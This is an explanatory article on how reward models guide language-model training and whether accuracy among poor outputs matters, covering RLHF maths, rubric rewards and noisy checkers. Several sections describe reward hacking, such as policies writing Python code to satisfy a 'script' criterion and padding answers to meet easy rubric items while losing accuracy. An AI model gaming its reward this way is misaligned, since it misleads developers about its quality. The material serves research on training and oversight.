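# Whether reward models must rank poor outputs accurately or only separate good from bad

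## How reward models are used and the ways they can misrank outputs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns a score, a single number that stands in for a human judgment of how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores because training involves far more answers than people could read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made reward models common, people compare a limited number of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI trained this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers the many variants used since.

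No reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, and it can misrank answers at any level of quality. A developer who pays people to compare two bad answers is improving the reward model's accuracy on answers that the finished language model should rarely produce. That money may be wasted if the reward model only needs to separate good answers from bad ones, or to rank the best answers well. But a language model that is new to a hard task may produce almost nothing but bad answers, and then the ranking among them is the only guidance available.

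The policy is the model in training, which one can think of as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The true quality of an output is how good it is by the standard that the reward model stands in for. Human verdicts on true quality are expensive, so researchers often simulate them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for example, uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. A poor output is one whose true quality falls below the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. This boundary is obvious in arithmetic, but somebody has to choose it for an essay or a piece of medical advice.

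### From comparisons to scores

The usual training data are preference pairs: two outputs for one prompt, the better labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". To turn such pairs into scores, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

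P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

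The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a reward model fitted this way has no boundary between good and bad answers unless someone adds one afterwards. The labelled pairs do not contain one either, because a labeller who compares two useless answers still marks one of them "chosen". The loss gives that pair the same weight as a pair of excellent answers with the same gap in score.

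The exact Bradley–Terry probabilities may not matter much. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to preserve the true order of the outputs, a property it calls order consistency, and that an ordinary classifier can also work. This condition applies to every pair of outputs, including pairs of poor ones. Much of the disagreement about poor outputs is over how far one can relax it.

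When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that comes with tests, developers often skip the comparisons and use a binary reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for everything else. This separates correct outputs from incorrect ones but doesn't rank the outputs within either group.

### What happens to the scores

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, use the scores to update the policy. The policy generates outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes each output's advantage, which is its score minus an estimate of the policy's current average score. Outputs that score above the average become more probable and those below it become less probable. The further a score is from the average, the larger the change. Because the average rises as the policy improves, an output that became more probable early in training may become less probable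 later with the same score.

Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

(average score) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. The divergence is large when the policy often writes things that the starting model hardly ever wrote, and β sets the price. As Lambert notes, many recipes for training on checkable problems now leave the penalty out. With it, the best possible policy has a simple form:

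π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model produces two outputs equally often and one scores two points higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often at β = 1 and about 55 times as often at β = 0.5. Because of the exponential, errors among high scores shift more probability than errors of the same size among low scores.

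Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy. The policy generates N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Two reward models that rank the outputs in the same order therefore select the same output, even if their scores differ. An error in scoring a poor output can affect the result only if it gives that output the highest score or if all N outputs are poor.

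Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, though one is implicit in it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both outputs in a preference pair, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy, the starting model and the pairs, so developers can train the policy on it directly. An output's implicit score is how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale. Each update raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit scores rank the rejected output higher.

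These methods expose different mistakes. Policy gradient training uses the score of every output the policy generates, best-of-N depends only on which output scores highest, and DPO learns from every pair in the data set, including any where both outputs are poor.

### Ranking accuracy and over-optimisation

The standard measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of compared outputs that it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correctly ranked only if the better output gets the higher score, or if two equally good outputs get the same score. Some tests compare one good output with several worse ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the good output above all the others. Public benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025) measure accuracy in broadly this way. Ranking accuracy is practical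 because it requires only human judgments of which output is better, not a numerical measure of true quality.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that the measure counts every wrong pair as equally harmful. It also depends on which pairs are tested, and a benchmark's outputs may be very different from those of the policy being trained. Finally, it ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues capture this with reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the outputs that the policy produces for one prompt. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Best-of-N would still pick the best output with such a model, but a policy gradient method would have almost no gradient to learn from.

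People worry about ranking errors because of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does get better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but a higher score no longer means higher quality. A typical symptom is a long, confident answer that scores well but is unhelpful. Strong enough optimisation concentrates probability on the highest-scoring output, so the result is only as good as that output.

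### Four kinds of error

Once a boundary separates good outputs from poor ones, a reward model can make four kinds of ranking error. It can misorder two poor outputs by scoring the worse one higher, for instance when a proof that fails in its first line outscores one that fails in its last. It can misorder two good outputs, for instance by scoring a sound answer above an excellent one. It can overrate a poor output by scoring it as high as a good one or higher; a common example is a fluent answer built on an invented fact. It can underrate a good output by scoring it as low as a poor one or lower, as happens when an automatic checker cannot parse a correct answer because of its formatting.

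When a reward model misranks a pair of outputs, it may have overrated the worse one or underrated the better one. If an answer of quality 3 outscores an answer of quality 7, only their places among the other outputs can show which error occurred. Ranking accuracy does not distinguish between the two errors. Yet the policy may learn to write an overrated poor output, whereas underrating a good output is a missed opportunity, and a minor one if other good outputs are available.

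### Six answers to one prompt

Reward models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Suppose a policy has written six answers to a prompt, with true qualities 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and answers above 5 count as good. Six answers make 15 pairs. Model A reverses the order of the three poor answers and ranks every other pair correctly. Model B does the same with the three good answers. Model C ranks a poor answer, the one of quality 3, above all the others, and model D ranks a good answer, the one of quality 7, below all the others. The last row of the table is a binary reward that gives 1 to each good answer and 0 to each poor one.

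| Reward | Order of the answers, highest score first | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the best-of-6 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 8, 7, 1, 2, 3 | 12 of 15 | 9 |
| Model B | 7, 8, 9, 3, 2, 1 | 12 of 15 | 7 |
| Model C | 3, 9, 8, 7, 2, 1 | 12 of 15 | 3 |
| Model D | 9, 8, 3, 2, 1, 7 | 12 of 15 | 9 |
| Binary | 7, 8 and 9 tied, then 1, 2 and 3 tied | 9 of 15 | 8 on average |

All four models have a ranking accuracy of 80%, and a benchmark made of these 15 pairs could not tell them apart. Best-of-6 returns the best answer under A and D, the least good of the acceptable answers under B, and an unacceptable one under C. The binary reward picks at random among the three good answers. Its six ties count as errors, so its accuracy is only 60%, yet it does better than B and far better than C. (Half a point for each tie would bring it to 80% as well, which says something about how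 much the convention matters.)

In policy gradient training, A's error matters less as training goes on, while B's eventually decides the outcome. Suppose the policy starts by writing each answer equally often, and the scores equal the true qualities except where a model goes wrong. Under A, the three poor answers get the scores 1, 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The average score is 5, so all three still lose probability, but in the wrong proportions. Under B, all three good answers gain probability at first. As the poor answers die out, the average climbs towards 8. The answer of quality 9, which B scores at 7, then falls below the average and begins to lose probability to the answer of quality 7. If C gives its overrated answer a score of 10, the average is about 6.2, and that answer gets the strongest upward push from the first step.

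These results all assume a policy that can already write good answers. If the sample holds only the answers of quality 1, 2 and 3, the conclusion about A reverses. Best-of-3 then returns quality 1 under A and quality 3 under B, C and D. The binary reward gives all three answers the same score, so best-of-3 returns quality 2 on average. In policy gradient training, the binary reward would give the policy nothing to learn from, because no answer scores above the average.

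### Three views

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy among the best outputs is what matters, and that a reward model that ranks those correctly can misgrade most of the rest with little harm. Others would accept a reward model that only separates good outputs from bad reliably. This view draws support from Shang and colleagues' argument that outputs scoring below the policy's average seldom gain probability, whatever their exact scores. Contrary to both views, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, and Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can improve by learning from the difference between a weak output and a weaker one.

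## The view that only the best outputs need accurate ranking

Training moves a policy towards whatever scores highest, so one would expect errors near the top of the scale to do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues, from the data-labelling company Scale AI and two American universities, formalised this intuition as a theorem and tested it by training language models, in work presented at ICLR 2026. They conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. They also make the stronger claim that accuracy in that region is enough to guide training.

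### Why high scores dominate

The argument rests on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which follows from the training objective in a few steps. For one prompt, training maximises the average, over the policy's outputs, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The score r(y) is the same thing as β log exp(r(y)/β), so the two terms merge into one logarithm and the average becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

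Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled.

Now sort the starting model's outputs by score and let u be an output's quantile, so that an output at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of what the starting model writes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes an output's score equal to its quantile. The starting model writes outputs from every quantile equally often, by definition. After the multiplication, the trained policy writes outputs at quantile u with density

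p(u) = exp(u/β) / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

At β = 0.2, the highest-scoring outputs become about 148 times as common as the lowest-scoring ones. The higher-scoring half of the starting model's outputs ends up with 92% of the probability.

Theorem 1 of the paper brings in true quality, also measured from 0 to 1 as a quantile of the starting model's outputs. An output of quality 0.7 beats 70% of them, so the trained policy's average quality is also its win rate against the starting model. If q(u) is the true quality of the output at score quantile u, then

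win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

A perfect reward model has q(u) = u. An imperfect one reorders the outputs, and the formula gives how much any particular reordering reduces performance. The KL divergence is the same for every reordering, so one can compare different errors at an equal distance from the starting model.

The theorem assumes that the policy reaches the optimum exactly. It also assumes that quality is measured in quantiles, which only relabels it, and that scores are uniformly distributed, which is more restrictive because it rules out ties (and therefore any binary reward) and scores that bunch together. If good outputs have nearly equal scores, the exponential gives them nearly equal weights, and accuracy at the top matters less. Finally, the score must depend only on true quality, so the theorem doesn't cover a reward model with a common bias such as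 preferring the longer of two equally good answers.

### What errors at the top and bottom cost

With a perfect reward model and β = 0.2, the formula gives a win rate of 0.807. If the reward model reverses the order of the worst half of the outputs, so that the worst output gets the score the median output should have, the win rate falls only to 0.792. If it reverses the order of the best half instead, the win rate falls to 0.632.

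At β = 0.2, each reversal lowers the average quality of the outputs it affects by 0.19, but the trained policy draws 92% of its outputs from the upper half and only 8% from the lower half. Reversing the upper half therefore reduces the policy's overall average quality more than reversing the lower half does. The ratio of the two losses is exactly exp(1/(2β)), which is about 12 at β = 0.2 and only 1.6 at β = 1.

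| β | Perfect reward model | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Ratio of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.632 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.595 | 148 |

So the asymmetry depends on optimisation pressure. Under a strong KL penalty, the policy still writes many mediocre outputs, so errors among them do almost as much harm as errors at the top. As the penalty weakens, errors in the worst half stop mattering and errors in the best half become very harmful. The fourth column also follows the pattern of over-optimisation. As the penalty weakens, the win rate rises to a peak of about 0.63 near β = 0.2, then falls towards 0.5 because the highest-scoring output is really one of median quality.

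This is good support for the claim that errors at the top do the most damage under strong optimisation, but the claim that accuracy at the top is sufficient needs more care. Zhang and colleagues plot what happens when a reward model ranks only the top share of outputs correctly and reverses the rest. They report that getting the top 10% right is enough to approach the optimal curve at moderate KL divergence, and that getting the top 40% right gives near-optimal results across the range. At β = 0.2, the formula gives 0.773 with the top 40% right, which is close to the 0.807 for a perfect reward model. With only the top 10% right it gives 0.493, slightly worse than not training at all, because 60% of the policy's outputs still come from the range that the reward model ranks in reverse. At β = 0.05 the same reward model reaches 0.842, against 0.950 for a perfect one. A small accurate region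 is therefore enough only when optimisation is strong enough to keep the policy's outputs inside it.

The paper's advice to distinguish excellent answers from great ones has a similar catch. At β = 0.2, reversing the order within the top tenth lowers the win rate by 0.003, less than the 0.014 lost by reversing the worst half. At β = 0.1, reversing the top tenth does more damage, lowering the win rate by 0.010 compared with 0.002 for the worst half. The losses within the top tenth are small partly because every output there already beats at least 90% of the starting model's outputs, so reordering them can't change the win rate much. The real loss would be larger where an excellent answer is worth far more than a great one, as with a correct diagnosis and a nearly correct one.

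### Poor outputs with high scores

The u in exp(u/β) is a quantile of the reward model's score, which differs from the quantile of true quality when the model overrates a poor output. Zhang and colleagues use a "worst c% wrong" case to show that errors at the bottom do little harm. In that case, the reward model reverses the order of the worst outputs but still places all of them below the rest. The case covers misordering among poor outputs but not overrating, so its small effect cannot show that the scores of poor outputs don't matter.

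The same formula can measure the effect of overrating poor outputs. If the reward model gives the worst 1% of outputs the highest scores and keeps the rest in the right order, the win rate at β = 0.2 drops from 0.807 to 0.768. That is more than twice the drop caused by reversing the order of the worst half. If the reward model does this to the worst 5%, the win rate is 0.634, about the same as after reversing the best half. Best-of-N has a similar problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that when very large scoring errors are not rare enough, drawing more samples lowers quality beyond a certain point.

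This is compatible with the view of Zhang and colleagues if "accuracy in the high-reward region" means accuracy about everything that scores highly, whatever its true quality. The reward model must then keep poor outputs from scoring highly as well as rank the good ones correctly. But keeping poor outputs out is a different requirement from ranking excellent answers above great ones, and a developer who collects only comparisons between strong answers may never see the poor outputs that score too high.

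The theorem also describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real training stops earlier. Shang and colleagues analyse the path that policy gradient methods take, in a simplified setting with exact gradients. They prove that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces, the two resulting policies stay close together for a while, and for longer the rarer those outputs are. A weak policy rarely produces excellent answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out when they explain why training examples at the top are hard to get. Errors about excellent answers may therefore do little harm in a short run from a weak start.

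### The rubric experiments

To test their theory, Zhang and colleagues needed reward models that differed in how accurately they ranked the best outputs. They used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria written for a single prompt, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 3. The language model GPT-4.1-mini checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

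GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt from the prompt alone. The researchers then showed it two answers to the same prompt and asked it to improve the rubric to distinguish between them. In one example, two answers correctly identify a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. Among other changes, the improved rubric adds a criterion on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer meets. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

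The experiment varied the source of the pairs. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, and "great" pairs came from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the settings with four pairs, each round scored all the candidate answers with the current rubric and compared the top two. The candidates in the "great and diverse" setting came from 16 leading models.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model without the usual finishing training, on 5,000 prompts from each of three data sets: a hand-picked set of everyday requests, prompts from LMArena (a site where the public compares chatbots) and medical questions. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. For medicine, the researchers also used HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria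 written by physicians. The table gives the win rates and each rubric's ranking accuracy, measured separately on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B (the high region) and pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base before GRPO training (the low region).

| Rubric | Everyday requests | LMArena | Medicine | HealthBench | Accuracy, high region | Accuracy, low region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
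| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The untrained policy won between 4% and 11% of these comparisons, so every rubric helped a great deal. The win rates rise down each column, but some of the steps are small. The difference between one good pair and one great pair is 4.1 percentage points in medicine but only 0.3 on LMArena, where each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy imitates example answers, reached 35.9% on everyday requests and 25.8% in medicine, ahead of the rubric from one good pair on both.

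In longer training runs in medicine, policies trained on the first rubric or on one refined with a single pair peaked early, and their win rates fell rapidly after about 60 steps. Refining the rubrics repeatedly on diverse great answers delayed this over-optimisation until about step 160 but did not prevent it. The reward rose similarly in all the runs, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the difference. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in finance, a third domain, both in win rates and on a benchmark with expert-written criteria.

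GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers used one model for both so that disagreement between rubric writer and judge would not affect the comparison, but this means that a rubric could raise the win rate by capturing GPT-4.1's preferences. The improvement on HealthBench makes it less likely that this explains the entire increase.

### Whether accuracy at the top explains the gains

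Zhang and colleagues say the last two columns of the table confirm that the refined rubrics worked by being more accurate at the top. (Ties count as errors and strong answers often tie, so figures below 50% do not mean that the rubrics did worse than chance.) High-region accuracy did rise more, from 40.3% to as much as 49.2%, but low-region accuracy also rose, from 66.2% to 69.8%. The set-up with the best win rates, four great and diverse pairs, had the best accuracy in the low region but not in the high region.

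The two columns predict the results about equally well. Ranking the five rubrics by high-region accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, except that the last two swap places. Ranking them by low-region accuracy also matches the win-rate order except for one swap, between the one-good-pair and one-great-pair rubrics. The gap between 49.2% and 47.9% is within sampling error, so it is weak evidence, and the same is true of the low-region gap between the one-good-pair and one-great-pair rubrics.

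The comparison between those two single-pair rubrics is still the best evidence for the theory. The rubric from the great pair was more accurate in the high region and, if anything, less accurate in the low region, and the policy trained on it did better on every measure. But this is only one comparison, and great pairs may also have improved the rubrics in ways that neither accuracy figure reflects.

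This design would have difficulty separating the effect of ranking good answers accurately from the effect of ranking poor ones accurately, because each criterion applies to every answer. A requirement to mention urgent imaging, added to distinguish two excellent answers, also ranks a poor answer that mentions imaging above a poor answer that doesn't. A cleaner test would scramble one reward model's scores among only the good answers, then among only the poor ones.

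The experiment also never used pairs of poor answers. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite presumably writes far better answers than the untrained policy, so the experiment compared pairs of good answers with pairs of great ones. The result supports using great pairs to refine a rubric, which is relevant to annotation decisions, but it doesn't show whether comparing two bad answers helps train a reward model.

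In another experiment, the researchers trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on medical answers, with GPT-4.1 supplying the preferences. The model trained on pairs written by the weak, untrained policy led to a win rate of 26.8%, as good as the rubric from one great pair. The model trained on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro led to only 22.4%, and to a lower HealthBench score. Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not change the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on a stronger model's answers picks up their superficial features, whereas a rubric restricts the reward to things that matter. This seems plausible. It also means that a reward model can need accuracy on the best outputs without needing to be trained on them, and an ordinary one may gain more from comparing the policy's own mediocre outputs.

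### Later work on rubric rewards

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, extends the argument to rubrics that change during training. It shows mathematically that over many policy updates, errors on outputs that keep scoring highly accumulate and can eventually put a worse output ahead of a better one, even if accuracy among low-scoring outputs stays acceptable. A rubric refined once before training may therefore go out of date as the policy changes.

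The method compares the policy's highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy has exploited a loophole, a language model adds a prohibition to the rubric, and any answer that violates it gets a reward of zero. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. If there is no loophole, the language model adds to the rubric the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

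Li and colleagues also tried each half of the method alone, which helps test whether finer distinctions among the best outputs are enough. Sharpening alone quickly raised the win rate against the reference answers, but the rate declined after about step 200. Repair alone was stable but levelled off lower. Only the combination kept improving for all 300 steps, reaching 47%, and three further runs of it all ended at 45%. The decline under sharpening alone fits the idea that overrated outputs build up unless someone removes them, although Li and colleagues note that the curve cannot show whether the original criteria or the new ones were at fault. Ranking strong answers more finely therefore helped a lot at first, but later training also had to guard against poor answers that scored well.

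In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study that shares three authors with *Chasing the Tail*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found overrating on a larger scale. They trained a small model on medical prompts, using a different collection of rubrics and a strong model to check answers against the criteria. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubrics, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

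One reason, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, is that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes that GPT-4.1 made to its rubrics and found that good pairs led it to add penalties and prohibitions somewhat more often than great pairs did, while great pairs more often led it to break complex criteria into parts. Good pairs may therefore be better at revealing what a rubric should forbid. However, the runs in *Chasing the Tail* did not suffer the same reversal, at least before over-optimisation set in. Their win rates, which came from a judge that did not see the rubrics, rose well above the untrained policy's.

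How a rubric combines its criteria also matters. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies learn to do this until their answers are less appropriate, by physicians' criteria, than the untrained model's. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the scores were combined was enough to shift this collapse; in science, the wording mattered too. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted average throughout and acknowledge that it is not optimal. Some of the over-optimisation in their runs may therefore have come from the averaging, which can give a seriously flawed answer a high score even if the criteria distinguish finely among excellent ones.

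## The view that a boundary between good and bad is enough

Under a binary reward, an answer with a disqualifying flaw fails no matter how many easy criteria it meets. Binary verdicts also take little work to produce, because a labeller or an automatic checker judges each answer once, without comparing it with another. They don't rank the answers within each group, and whether that ranking would be useful depends on how training uses the scores. Shang and colleagues analysed this question for policy gradient methods in April 2026, sorting scoring errors into those that slow a policy's improvement, those that make no difference and those that speed it up.

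### Why low scores hardly matter

Their analysis concerns a simplified policy that answers one prompt from a fixed list of outputs. Each output has a logit, and the policy turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Raising one logit a little makes that output more probable and the others less so. If V is the policy's average score, this changes V at a rate of π(y) × (r(y) − V). A policy gradient step moves each logit in proportion to its effect on V. In the simplest case, where the outputs have nothing in common,

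change in the logit of y ∝ π(y) × (r(y) − V).

An output's logit rises when its score is above the current average, V, and falls when its score is below V. With exact gradients V never decreases, so the logit of an output that scores below the starting average falls for the entire run. A lower score makes the logit fall faster, but the speed also depends on the output's probability, π(y). As that probability shrinks, the exact score soon makes almost no difference. Shang and colleagues therefore class a wrong score below the starting average as benign, unless the output is of the highest quality.

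An output's probability can rise even while its logit falls. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, the correct answer 9% of the time and a second wrong answer 1% of the time, with scores of 0, 1 and 0.05. The second wrong answer scores below the average, V, of about 0.09, yet its probability rises at first because the common wrong answer loses so much. It would rise about as much with a score of 0, so the exact score still hardly matters. The scores of common poor outputs do matter, because they affect V. Lowering the score of a common output lowers V and can leave mediocre outputs above it.

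The boundary in this argument is the policy's average reward, not the line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. A weak policy's average can be well within the range of poor outputs' scores, and the exact scores of the poor outputs above it matter. With a graded reward, the boundary rises as the policy improves. With a binary reward, the average is the pass rate, so every pass counts as above average and every fail as below it throughout training.

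The factor π(y) also explains why errors on rare outputs do little harm in a short run, but this guarantee weakens quickly as the run gets longer. To guarantee that two rewards produce nearly the same policy up to time T, the outputs on which they differ must start with a total probability below a limit that shrinks like exp(−10B²T), where B measures the size of the outputs' numerical features. With B = 1 and the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues use in their simulations, making those outputs a thousand times rarer extends the guarantee by only about seven steps. This is a worst-case bound, and real policies may stay close for much longer, but it doesn't ensure that a rare output with an inflated score will stay rare.

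### When an accurate score slows training

An error can even help. In one simulation, the best output scores 1, a mediocre output scores 0.8 and three bad outputs score −1. The policy starts by writing the mediocre output half the time and the best one 5%, 10% or 15% of the time. At 5%, the average score is 0, so the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre output's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This difference is large enough that the best output's probability falls at first. By the time the bad outputs have almost disappeared, the average is close to 0.8. The best output's logit then rises at a rate of only 0.2 times a tiny probability, so training stalls.

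If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward starts at −0.9, the best output's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, all the other logits fall, and the policy moves straight to the best output. Choosing the reward with the higher starting variance, the measure that Razin and colleagues proposed, would have been a mistake here, because the variance starts at 0.82 under the accurate scores and 0.19 under the wrong ones. The accurate reward becomes slow only later, when the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output and the variance collapses.

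Theorem 1 in the paper proves that this delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability, p, shrinks. The time needed to approach the best possible quality grows at least as fast as 1/p^(14/13) under the accurate reward and at most as fast as 1/p under the wrong one. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, however, doubling only when p becomes about 8,000 times smaller.

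Real answers also share features, so learning to write one can help or hinder learning another. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning it need not hinder the policy, and if the two are extremely similar, lowering the mediocre output's reward can prevent the policy from reaching the best one. If their features conflict, the policy stalls for longer, sometimes permanently. Learning to write a proof with one missing step probably helps a policy learn the full proof, but a habit of guessing the final answer probably does not.

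Shang and colleagues group the errors as follows, and also use the groups to design an alternative to ranking accuracy.

| Scoring error | Condition | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score below the policy's starting average | The output is not one of the very best | Usually none |
| Wrong score for a rare output | The starting policy almost never writes it | Negligible |
| Low score for a mediocre output | The policy writes it more often than the best output | Can speed up improvement |
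| Middling score for a poor output | The policy writes it more often than the best output | Can stall improvement |
| Score above the best output's for a poor output | None | Can make the policy settle on it |

The fourth row shows a problem with the view that order among poor outputs never matters. A reward model can score a poor output above the policy's average reward but below a good output, and this can be enough to keep the policy producing the poor output.

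A binary reward that fails the mediocre output makes the helpful error in the third row by design. One that passes it has the opposite effect. In the simulation, the best and mediocre outputs would both score 1, the mediocre output's logit would rise ten times as fast as the best output's, and nothing later in training would favour the best one. The theorem therefore supports a strict boundary, provided that the policy sometimes produces outputs that pass.

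### Partial credit against all-or-nothing

To test this on language models, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two extra instructions with every prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. The two instructions were the same for every prompt within a data set. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction that the response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

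When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other before training, partial credit could leave it following only the easier one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. When it started out following the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, behaved similarly.

According to the paper's appendix, the binary reward succeeded in only about half the runs in the setting where it had beaten partial credit. In the other runs, the model learned neither instruction. A developer who needs both instructions followed should still prefer this to a model that reliably follows one, but a developer who values each instruction separately gains nothing on average, because learning both in half the runs averages about one instruction per run.

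With some other pairs of instructions, the model quickly learned both under partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. The binary reward failed completely on some of these pairs, often because the model almost never followed both instructions at first and so had no passes to learn from. The researchers tried several pairs and reported representative ones, so the experiment shows that each outcome can happen, but not how often.

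### Checkers that make mistakes

These experiments used a checker that could verify both instructions exactly, but most checkers are less reliable. They may accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly make false fails, for instance because "1/2" and "0.5" do not match as text, while language models acting as judges tend to make false passes.

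The simplest theory treats these errors as random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that a checker reverses the right verdict at two fixed rates, one for wrong answers and one for correct ones. The average reward of a correct answer then exceeds that of a wrong answer by

J = 1 − (false-pass rate) − (false-fail rate).

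A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false fails and no false passes, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker had 16.2% false fails and 33.6% false passes, for a J of about 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that under this assumption the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, the policy moves towards correct answers and eventually does as well as it would with a perfect checker, though at J = 0.5 it needs about twice as many steps. If J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. When they trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted verdicts, the direction reversed at J = 0. Other experiments also found that policies tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B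 reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

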